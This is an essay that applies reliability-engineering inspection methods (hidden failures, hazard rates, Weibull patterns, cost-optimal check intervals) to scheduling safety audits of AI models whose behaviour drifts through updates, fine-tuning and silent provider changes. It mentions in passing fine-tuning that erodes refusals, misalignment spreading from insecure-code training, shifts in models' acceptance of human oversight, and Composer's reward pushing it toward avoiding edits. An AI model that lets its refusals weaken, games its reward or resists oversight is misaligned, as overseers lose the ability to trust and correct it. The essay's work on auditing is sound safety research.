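# Inspection intervals from reliability engineering and the timing of audits for changing AI models

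## What is inspected, and what counts as failure in a changing AI model

Reliability engineering studies how equipment fails and what its owners can do about it. Some parts wear down, some crack slowly, and some stop working without anyone noticing, so much of the practical work is deciding how long each part can go between checks. People who test AI models face a similar timing problem, because many models keep changing after release and a test result describes a model only as it was when it was tested.

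Normal daily use is poor evidence about functions it rarely exercises. A standby hydraulic pump on an aircraft sits idle while the main pump works. If the standby pump seizes, flights continue normally, and the crew learns of the fault only when the main pump fails and they switch over. Similarly, a provider may update a language model several times after it passes its safety tests. If one of the updates weakened its refusal of dangerous requests, the model could still draft letters and explain tax forms, and nearly all of its users would never find out because they never make such requests.

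A *drifting model* is an AI system whose behaviour changes after its last check. An *audit* is a planned check of a model's behaviour or internals against a stated requirement. It corresponds to an engineer's inspection.

### The engineers' terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a manual that two United Airlines maintenance specialists wrote for the US Department of Defense. It defines a *functional failure* as an item's inability to meet a specified performance standard. By this definition, a pump that runs below its specified pressure has failed, even though it has not broken down. Whether an item has failed also depends on how it is used. An engine that burns a lot of oil may be acceptable on short flights but would run out of oil on long ones. A single item can fail in several ways. An aircraft's brakes must stop the plane,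 slow it gradually, help it turn on the ground and keep it from skidding, and the loss of any one of these functions is a separate functional failure.

A *hidden failure* is a functional failure that nobody notices in normal use until someone checks for it or needs the lost function. Nowlan and Heap describe two sorts of item that can fail this way. An engine's fire detector works throughout the flight but gives no sign if it stops working. The fire extinguisher does nothing until there is a fire, and the crew finds out only then whether it works. A drifting model can have both sorts. A filter that screens every message for dangerous content resembles the detector. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is closer to the extinguisher, because it is not used until such a request arrives. An occasion when someone needs a protective function is called a *demand*.

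Such items are worth checking on a schedule because an unseen failure can make a disaster much more likely. Suppose two items each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given flight, independently of each other, and losing both would be a disaster. If both work at take-off, the chance of losing both on that flight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed unseen, the chance is 1 in 100.

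An inspection schedule needs a unit for measuring an item's exposure to failure, called the item's *operating clock*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009) mentions flying hours, calendar time, landings, rounds fired and number of starts. The *inspection interval* is the number of these units between two successive checks. Nowlan and Heap's examples include 60 operating hours for the filter of one fuel pump, and 500 flight cycles or 134 days, whichever comes first, for part of one engine's compressor. The choice of clock is less obvious for AI models. A model that nobody retrains, running in software that nobody touches, can go a year without changing, while another goes through hundreds of versions in the same year. A count of updates or requests may therefore measure exposure better than a count of days.

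### Four ways a deployed model changes

The most direct change to a model is an update to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. For most models this still happens in large, infrequent steps. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning, but they acknowledge that developers train most systems, freeze them and release them, and that most language model providers release a new model every few months. One of their exceptions is Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

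Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its larger coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into a reward signal, uses that signal to adjust all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. At that pace, about 430 versions could be released between audits held 90 days apart.

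Fine-tuning produces a variant of a finished model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, mentions customer service, legal research and medical triage as typical purposes. He also cites evidence against relying on the original model's safety tests for the variant. One study found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode safety training. Another found that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code.

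The practice was common in 2026, though one large provider had begun withdrawing from it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a notice to developers, dated 7 May 2026, about its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to an email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing variants keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can still fine-tune it.

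Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Many assistants store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model later. Two customers of the same model may then have systems that behave differently, and an audit that starts with an empty memory may describe neither. Behdin and colleagues accept that this sort of accumulated context can be regarded as a form of learning, but leave open how far it can go. By 2026 stored memory was an ordinary product feature, while automatically transferring its contents into the weights was still research. On 27 October 2026 Google Research published a method in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discusses the consequences "if this design ships".

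The remaining source of change is the provider. Most customers reach a model by sending requests to a name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that one such name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in nineteen months. Besides replacing the weights, a provider can change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the safety filters, the routing of requests between models, or the numerical precision at which it runs the weights.

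AI models served through APIs already changed often in 2025 while keeping the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points at ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not discuss the details, and Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

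This makes it hard to say exactly what an auditor has inspected. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 by having them decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth kept its name but behaved differently. Facchini calls a change in how a provider serves the same model *version drift*, and the replacement or removal of the model behind a name *product drift*. An auditor can still re-inspect a model after version drift, but after product drift the original model may no longer be available.

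A pump's serial number shows which pump was inspected. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent way, at any of nine providers, for outsiders to match the model they were using to the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not link them to the dated versions customers can call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the contents are identical.

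### A failure that someone can count

To calculate an inspection interval, one needs a failure rate, which depends on what counts as a failure. Nowlan and Heap point out that one airline may log the removal of a worn engine as a failure while another logs it as scheduled work. When an organisation revises its definitions, its reported failure rate changes even if the equipment stays the same.

The same thing would happen with models. Suppose a model must comply with no more than 1 percent of the requests in a large, fixed set of clearly harmful ones (an illustrative figure), and five monthly audits give compliance rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 percent. The model failed between the third and fourth audits, but under a 2 percent limit it would not have failed. The choice of limit therefore determines whether this history adds a failure to the statistics, which changes any audit interval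 based on them.

A failure limit also needs a test large enough to check it. Kaplan's test uses 35 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and classifies each reply as a refusal or as compliance. It may work well for comparing a model before and after a change, which is how he uses it, but it is far too small to certify a 1 percent limit. With one answer per question, a single compliant answer gives a rate of 2.9 percent. Even if the model refuses all 35 requests, and they are a random sample of harmful requests, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Supporting the claim that the rate is below 1 percent takes roughly 300 questions with no compliant answers.

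The requirement also has to name the settings, because the same model can behave differently with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. As the example of the brakes suggests, a limit on harmful compliance should be paired with a limit on refusals of legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would meet the first limit, however strict, and be useless.

By contrast, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model "is misaligned", meaning roughly that its tendencies depart from what its developers or users intend. Researchers publish misalignment rates, usually by having a second AI model grade the answers, but Kaplan asks what a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 percent would mean. Two runs on an unchanged model can produce different rates because the model's answers vary between attempts and the grader makes mistakes, and few studies report how large this variation is. The rate can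 also depend on the answer format. In work by Dickson that Kaplan cites, the misalignment rate of fine-tuned models doubled when the models were asked to answer in a structured data format. Averaging can also hide changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, the overall score stayed the same while self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted.

Misalignment may be real, but an interval calculation cannot use it until someone has broken it into requirements with questions, a scoring rule and limits. Kaplan does the first part of this, and his scoring rules show how much judgement remains. For example, he counts a hedged reply to a question about self-interest as not aligned.

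A stated limit also keeps failure apart from mere change. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, includes a measure of change between consecutive versions *t* and *t*+1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a human, and D is the probability that the two versions differ. If the old version complies with 8 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new version complies with a different 8, D is 1.6 percent, but the compliance rate stays at 0.8 percent and the model still meets its 1 percent limit. If the new version instead complies with the original 8 and 8 more, D is only 0.8 percent, but the compliance rate rises to 1.6 percent and the model fails. *RADE* therefore uses D to find the requests that need a closer look. D does not detect a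 change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

### What a check is for

The same set of test questions can serve quite different purposes, and the right timing depends on the purpose.

Nowlan and Heap call the search for failures that have already happened *failure-finding*. A mechanic does this by running the standby pump, and an auditor does it by sending the harmful requests to the model that customers are using and comparing the result with the limit. Both checks shorten the time during which a seized pump might be needed or a model that no longer refuses might receive a harmful request, but they don't prevent or undo the failure.

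Other inspections look for failures that are still developing. On certain jet engines, the turbine blades work loose in their mountings well before they break off, while the engine still runs normally. A mechanic who turns the turbine slowly and feels the blades with a probe can find the looseness and take the engine out of service. The loosening is a *potential failure*, the earliest point at which anyone can detect a developing failure.

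Something similar happened with Composer. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to code, and it was not penalized for code it did not write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Such checks are worth scheduling only if a problem has a detectable stage that lasts long enough for someone to act, which is not the case when a single update raises harmful compliance from 0.4 percent to 5 percent.

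A check can also be used to decide whether to accept a change, in which case its date depends on the change. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through its test suites before release. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement before they switch. Such checks work as long as the person responsible knows that a change is coming. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes them for businesses that build on other companies' models. It reports a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, but the version written the next day failed one. The paper presents this as a sign of an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, which is possible, but ordinary variation between two answers from the same model would look the same.

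Engineers have numerical methods that use a few measured quantities to set intervals for failure-finding and for catching failures early. These methods were developed for machines such as pumps, where a fleet has many near-identical units whose failures can be counted, and a pump tested on Monday is still the same pump on Tuesday. Drifting models may break both assumptions, but they may also satisfy them well enough for some purposes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), for example, used a measured rate of drift at one firm to estimate how long an evaluation there stays informative. How well the engineers' methods apply to AI models probably depends on the method and the kind of change. Most of the methods rely on the failure rate, so that is the place to begin.

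## What a failure rate says about when to inspect

An item's *failure rate*, or hazard rate, is the chance that it fails in the next short period, given that it has survived so far. Nowlan and Heap calculate one for the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7, an engine of the Boeing 737. Out of 1,000 engines that enter service, 692 reach 1,000 operating hours without failing and 639 reach 1,200 hours. The 53 that fail in between are 5.3 percent of the original 1,000, but 7.7 percent of the 692 that were still running at 1,000 hours. Someone deciding whether to keep a 1,000-hour engine in service needs the second figure, the failure rate over those 200 hours.

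In general, let S(t) be the probability that an item survives to age t, and let f(t) be the density of failures at that age, as a share of all the items that started. The failure rate is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

and it determines survival in turn:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The age t can be in any unit of the operating clock. If the clock moves in whole steps, survival is a product: S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) use this version for chatbots in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They take questions that a model has answered correctly, send up to eight follow-up messages designed to make it change its answer, and count the turns until it gives a wrong one. If the risk were 5 percent at every turn (an illustrative figure), about 66 percent of the conversations would get through all eight turns without a wrong answer.

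### Constant, falling and rising rates

The simplest case is a constant failure rate λ, which gives the exponential distribution, S(t) = e^(−λt). An item with this distribution does not age, so if it works now, it is as likely as a new one to survive any further period, however long it has run.

The Weibull distribution lets the rate change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k) and h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

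The scale s is the age by which about 63 percent of items have failed. The shape k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when k = 1. It rises when k is above 1, and at k = 2 it doubles whenever the age doubles. It falls when k is below 1, and at k = 0.5 it drops by about 30 percent whenever the age doubles.

The table below shows three cases, each with a scale of 1,000 hours. The checks in the last column are spaced so that a unit that works at one check always has a 5 percent chance of failing before the next.

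| Shape k | Chance that a new unit fails within 100 hours | Chance that a unit that has survived 1,000 hours fails within the next 100 | Gaps before the first, second and third checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 4.8% | 2.6, 7.9 and 13 hours |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 51, 51 and 51 hours |
| 2 | 1.0% | 19% | 226, 94 and 72 hours |

Replacing a working 1,000-hour unit with a new one helps at k = 2, makes no difference at k = 1 and does harm at k = 0.5, where it raises the risk of failure over the next 100 hours more than fivefold. Inspection can be useful in all three cases, but the spacing differs. Checks should get closer together as the unit ages if the failure rate is rising, and most should come near the start if it is falling.

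Even where the failure rate rises with age, replacement may not be worth it. Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for scheduled rework: the rate must climb rapidly at some identifiable age, a large proportion of units must survive to that age, and the rework must restore the original resistance to failure. The JT8D-7 engine's failure rate climbs gradually. Without an age limit, 552 engines fail and go to the workshop per million hours of operation. A limit of 2,000 hours reduces the failures to 416, but mechanics then also remove 302 engines that have not failed, so the workshop receives 718 in all.

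### The six age patterns

According to *MSG-3, The Intelligent Maintenance* (Gdalevitch, 2000), everything in early aviation was overhauled at a specified time, on the intuitive belief that mechanical parts wear out. When United Airlines began to lengthen the time between overhauls, it plotted failure rates against age for many aircraft components to check that reliability was not falling. Nowlan and Heap report that the curves fell into six patterns.

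| Pattern | Failure rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and fairly steady, then a steep rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| B | Constant or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no age at which the rise turns steep | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | D, E and F: 89% |
| E | Constant at all ages | (included above) |
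| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | (included above) |

Patterns D, E and F have no wear-out age, so an age limit would not have helped about 89 percent of the items. The bathtub curve described 4 percent, though many people took it to be typical.

Most items with patterns A and B were simple ones, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures don't cluster around a single age unless one kind of failure dominates. The percentages also count every item equally, no matter how dangerous its failures are. Turbine disks can crack from metal fatigue with terrible results, so airlines still discard them at a fixed age, sometimes as little as a quarter of the average age at which disks failed in tests.

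These shares describe aircraft parts of the 1960s and 1970s, and there is no reason to expect the same ones among AI models, but the reasoning still applies. Stored weights do not wear, so a developer who replaced a model every six months just because of its age would be assuming pattern A or B without evidence. Such evidence takes time to gather even for machines. When an aircraft type enters service, airlines rarely have enough data to schedule rework, and they collect it afterwards through a process called age exploration.

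Scheduled overhaul does not help when the failure rate is constant, because overhaul can only return an item to like-new condition, and a new item is no less likely to fail than an old one. Under pattern F, a new item is more likely to fail, and Nowlan and Heap found that scheduled overhaul often raised the failure rate of a stable system by bringing back the early failures.

Checks for hidden failures are still useful under a constant rate, because the chance that the item has failed grows with the time since the last check. Nowlan and Heap give the example of a hidden function with a constant rate of 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours. If it works at one check, the chance that it has failed is 22 percent after 500 hours, 39 percent after 1,000 hours and 63 percent after 2,000 hours. These figures are the same for a new unit and one that has been in service for ten years, so a single interval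 can serve for the item's whole life. Where the true rate is unknown, Nowlan and Heap assume a constant rate and deliberately set it high.

### A clock for a changing model

A pump's running hours measure both how much it has worn and how often someone has needed it. For a drifting model, these require separate counts. Answering a request does not normally alter the weights, so the number of requests shows how often a failure could do harm, while the number of updates shows how often a new failure could have arisen. A model that learns from its users' requests falls between the two cases, because requests do change it, but only once the developer has trained on them.

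The best unit for measuring an inspection interval therefore depends on the kind of change. Counting updates suits a developer who releases new weights, and counting training runs suits a business that fine-tunes a model. For an assistant that stores memories, the number of conversations with a given user is probably better than either. A customer whose provider changes the model without saying so has to count days instead, which works poorly if the provider makes no changes for three months and then five in a week.

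Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of weakening a model's refusals below the required level, independently of the others. A model that changes twice a year would have a 0.2 percent chance of at least one such failure per year. A model that changes as often as Cursor's coding model, which had about 430 versions in 90 days, would have a 35 percent chance in a single quarter. Unlike a pump, which stays broken until someone fixes it, the model might also recover through a later update, so the chance that it is in a failed state at the end of the quarter could be lower.

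*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compares two possible clocks within a single task, the number of steps and the length of the text that the model has to keep in view. Nine models carried out sequences of operations, such as updating account balances, in three arrangements. In the first, they received one operation per turn and kept the whole history. In the second, the history was shortened, and in the third, all the operations arrived in one message. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the first arrangement, 0.69 in the second and 0.40 in the third. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and the length of the text does not. The evidence for this is slightly weaker because shortening the history also removed earlier work that the models may have needed. But the similar slopes in the first and third arrangements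 suggest that a count of operations is a better clock than a count of turns.

An update resembles an overhaul in that it can replace the whole working model at once, but the timing of failures can differ. Overhauls can be followed by a cluster of early failures, since an engine with a badly fitted part may run for some hours before it fails. If an update has weakened a model's refusals, the model fails its requirement from the first request, even though the failure is discovered later. On a calendar clock, the chance of a new failure of this kind would be concentrated at each release and close to zero in between. Reports of trouble might still arrive over several weeks, with the most common problems first, and make the model appear to be settling down. Testing this would take dated records of updates and failures for many deployed models, which the studies of AI agents described below do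 not have.

### How a falling rate can appear when nothing improves

Failure rates usually come from groups, and a group can mislead. Suppose someone follows 1,000 models. Half of them fail at a constant rate of 1 a year and the other half at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. At the start the average rate is 0.55. The fragile models fail sooner, so they make up less and less of the group that remains. After two years about 68 of the fragile models and 409 of the robust ones have not failed. The rate among these 477 survivors is

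(68 × 1 + 409 × 0.1) / 477 ≈ 0.23

The failure rate has fallen by more than half, although no model has improved. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to these failures would get a shape parameter below 1 and might conclude that models become safer with age.

For a survivor picked at random, 0.23 failures a year is the right rate, because survival is evidence that a model is robust. But a fragile model that has been lucky for two years still has a failure rate of 1 a year. Its chance of failing in the next three months is 22 percent, while the group's rate implies 5.5 percent. An auditor who lengthened every model's interval because the group's rate had dropped would leave the fragile ones unchecked for far too long. Sorting the models by something that predicts fragility, such as how their developer tests updates, would help. An update may also turn a robust model into a fragile one, and its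 two years without a failure would then be weak evidence about how it will perform.

The same effect may be present in the chatbot conversations. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change of content from one follow-up message to the next made a wrong answer more likely, while a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that the models adapt. The fragile conversations may also have failed after the early changes, leaving only the robust ones.

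Pooling can even produce a curve that fits hardly any of the systems in it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test on eight models. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the run. Overall, 6.2 percent of runs ended at the first step, and after that fewer than 1 percent of the remaining runs ended at each step on average. That looks like pattern F. But individual models differed: GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had one peak early and another late. Telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult also multiplied the odds of giving in at a given step by more than eight. The task is artificial, and taking a smaller reward early is not much like failing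 a safety requirement, but the experiment shows that a pooled rate can hide large differences between models and between instructions.

### Attempts to measure the failure rate of AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, often with tools. Since 2025 several researchers have fitted failure rates to agents, and they disagree about whether the rate stays constant, falls or rises as a task goes on. Each rate covers a single attempt at a task, and the next attempt starts afresh, normally with the same model. The rates therefore cannot show how likely a model is to stop meeting a requirement over six months of updates. The disagreement does show how difficult it is to find out even whether a failure rate rises or falls.

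Most of the argument is about data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks and records how long people need for the same ones. An agent's *50 percent horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A constant rate would result if a task were a long chain of small subtasks, each with its own risk of failure, and one failed subtask made the whole task fail.

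The proposal predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant failure rate fit human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant rate implies about 6 percent on tasks of twelve hours, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent of those.

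Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A constant failure rate would have given a shape parameter of 1. The fitted value was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis because the value was below 1 for every model.

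Hamilton's comparison did not settle which curve to use. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models, and METR's own S-shaped curve, the log-logistic, fitted better for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle, where most of the data lie, but far apart at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99 percent horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes 99 percent of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. The choice between a constant and a falling failure rate matters nearly as much. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, the 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds if the rate is constant and 3 seconds if it falls according to a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Fitting a curve to common failures is therefore a risky way to estimate the rate of rare ones, which are usually what a safety audit is about.

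The claim that the rate falls has a deeper problem. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, so the curve for a single agent averages over easy and hard tasks. This is the mixture effect again, with tasks in place of models. Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote that it could explain the apparent fall, and Zhao (2026) proves in a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that METR's curves cannot rule this out. Any log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant rate. If the tasks share a Weibull shape k and differ only in difficulty, the same curve can arise from any k at or above β. A slope of 0.8 therefore fits a falling rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising one (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant rates and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which a reader could easily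 mistake for evidence of a falling rate.

Given some assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task, since both require 60 minutes without a failure. Two 30-minute successes are more likely than one 60-minute success if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls. In Zhao's model this holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, because both runs are of the same task.

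The method gave no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's records, and it pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in the first data release. The results from the second release were less clear. When Zhao left out tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than measured by timing people, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the runs of a task are independent, that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty per minute as short ones, and that a 60-minute task is like a 30-minute task continued. None of these assumptions can be confirmed from METR's data. If long tasks are harder per minute than short ones, the rate would seem to rise even if nothing builds up within a run. Zhao's proof that the earlier inference fails is much stronger than the evidence that the rate rises.

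To settle the question, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. Mittal comes close with a task in which an agent follows a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two and four links, but its success rate fell to 87 percent with eight and 13 percent with sixteen. This implies a failure rate of about 3 percent per link between the fourth and the eighth, and about 21 percent per link after that. But the numbers are noisy. The success rates are all close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests about 15 runs per chain length, and a smaller Qwen model did better with sixteen links than with four.

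Mittal's main evidence for a rising failure rate is that the average accuracy of each step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This drop may have another cause. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover after a first error, but does not say that the averages exclude the steps after that error. If the averages include those steps, accuracy would fall even under a constant failure rate. With a 5 percent chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and no recovery, average accuracy would drop from 76 percent in the first ten steps to 27 percent in the last ten. The study's forecasts also call for caution because they do not follow from its own formula. With a success rate of 0.61 per step, the formula gives about 2 percent over eight steps, but Mittal projects 42 percent.

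Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ord and Hamilton described how success declines across a collection of tasks, Zhao tried to recover the rate within each task, and Mittal averaged the accuracy of steps that may have come after the failure. They all had plenty of data. METR's first release alone contains more than 41,000 runs, and Mittal analysed more than 10,000.

An auditor of a drifting model has far less evidence. If a model passes twelve monthly audits in a row, and the chance of failure is the same every month, that chance could still be as high as 22 percent a month at 95 percent confidence. If a hundred models each passed twelve audits, the limit would fall to about 0.25 percent, but it would apply only to the average across the hundred, and some models could have a much higher chance of failure.

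## Failures that stay hidden until someone checks

Even a rough failure rate is enough to calculate an inspection interval for a hidden failure. The simplest method limits the share of time that an item spends in service after it has failed and before anyone knows. Suppose the item has a constant failure rate L, and a mechanic checks it every T units of time and repairs it at once if it has failed. If it works at one check, the chance that it has failed by time t afterwards is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is close to Lt as long as Lt is small. This chance climbs in almost a straight line from zero to LT, so its average over the interval is half of that:

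unavailable fraction ≈ LT/2

If an item fails on average once in ten years (L = 0.1 a year) and its owner will accept 1 percent unavailability, setting LT/2 equal to 0.01 gives an inspection interval T of 0.2 years, or 73 days.

The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT), which comes to 0.99 percent in this example. The approximation gets worse as LT grows, but it is conservative because it overestimates the average. At LT = 1 it gives 50 percent, while the true figure is 37 percent.

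The chance of a hidden failure also rises within the interval, from close to zero on the day after a check to 2 percent by the seventy-third day. To keep it below 1 percent at all times, an owner would have to check about every 36 days.

Safety engineers call the average the *probability of failure on demand*. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret it in two ways: the chance that a protective function cannot respond when needed, and the mean share of a test interval it spends out of action. They add that the name is slightly misleading, because the number does not depend on how often demands occur. A standby pump needed once in ten years and a filter that screens a message every second have the same unavailable fraction if L and T are the same.

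One of their examples also shows how slowly evidence about L builds up. A technician who tests a component once a year would run about 56 tests before finding the first failure. In an installation with 25 such components, the technician would find a failure about every two years.

The rule also works when time is measured in updates. In the earlier example of 430 updates in 90 days, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, an audit every 90 days gives LT = 0.43. The model's average chance of being in a failed state is then about 19 percent, provided that no later update undoes the damage. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the developer would have to audit every 20 updates, or roughly every four days.

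The factor of one half assumes that failures occur at random moments between checks, which may not be true of failures caused by updates. If a developer audits a model at the end of each quarter and releases a new version the next morning, a failure caused by the release goes undetected for almost the whole quarter, and the unavailable fraction is about LT. If the developer instead audits each new version just before releasing it, the failures that the audit can find never reach users. No inspection interval can achieve this for a pump, which can fail on any day.

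Some machines are unavailable while they are being checked. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a standby system that is out of service during its tests and repairs. If these take an average of d hours per interval and the failure rate is L, the interval that minimises total unavailability is √(2d/L). With four hours per test and L = 0.1 a year, it is about 35 days, and more frequent testing would make the system less available. An auditor can test a copy of a model while customers keep using the original, so this limit rarely applies to AI audits, whose frequency depends mainly on money and staff.

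### Balancing the cost of checks against the cost of delay

The 1 percent limit in the first example was the owner's choice. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) replaced such limits with costs. In their model, which Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call the most famous of its kind, an item starts work at time 0 and fails at a random time with a known distribution. Checks take no time, never miss a failure and do the item no harm. Each check costs c1. Each unit of time between the failure and its discovery costs c2, and the process ends when a check finds the failure. If the checks take place at times T₁, T₂ and so on, with T₀ = 0, the expected cost is

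C = Σₖ ∫ [c1(k + 1) + c2(Tₖ₊₁ − t)] f(t) dt

where k runs from 0 upwards and each integral runs from Tₖ to Tₖ₊₁. A failure at time t in that gap costs k + 1 checks, plus the loss while it waits for the next one.

If the failure rate is constant and the checks are evenly spaced, the cost becomes (c1 + c2T)/(1 − e^(−LT)) − c2/L. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the condition for the best interval:

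e^(LT) − (1 + LT) = L·c1/c2

For small LT the left side is close to (LT)²/2, so

T ≈ √(2c1/(L·c2))

Per unit of time, the checks cost c1/T and undetected failures cost c2 × LT/2. As the interval T grows, the first cost falls and the second rises, and their sum is lowest where they are equal. According to the chapter, shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time, with the cost of placing an order in place of c1 and the cost of storage in place of c2.

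Suppose that a deployed model stops meeting a safety requirement at a rate of L = 0.5 a year, and that each day of undetected failure does 1 million dollars' worth of harm. Both figures are assumptions. If a full audit costs 500,000 dollars, then

T = √(2 × 500,000 / ((0.5/365) × 1,000,000)) ≈ 27 days

The developer would pay about 6.75 million dollars a year for audits and expect to lose the same amount to undetected failures. If an automated test costs 500 dollars and finds the same failures, the best interval is about 20 hours, and testing and expected losses together come to roughly 430,000 dollars a year. The best interval varies with the square root of the price of a check, so making the check a thousand times cheaper shortens the interval by a factor of about 32. Finding the same failures is a demanding condition, because a cheap test is likely to miss some that a full audit would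 catch.

The cost rule and the 1 percent limit can give different audit intervals. With audits every 27 days, the model would be in a failed state about 1.9 percent of the time, and meeting the 1 percent limit would require an audit about every 15 days. A developer who has to account for both should use the shorter interval.

The square root makes the rule fairly tolerant of errors. If the true failure rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only about 25 percent above the minimum. However, nobody has measured the rate of this kind of AI failure, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which changes the interval by a factor of ten. For the 500,000-dollar audit, the interval is 85 days at a rate of 0.05 failures a year and 8.5 days at a rate of 5 a year.

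An error of that size is expensive whether the assumed rate is too high or too low. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 a year. A developer who assumes 50 would audit every 2.7 days and spend about 68 million dollars a year, nearly all of it on audits. A developer who assumes 0.005 would audit every 270 days and lose about 60 million, nearly all of it through undetected failures. The developer pays for the audits, but other people may suffer most of the harm from failures, so a developer who counts only its own losses will use too small a value of c2 and wait too long between audits.

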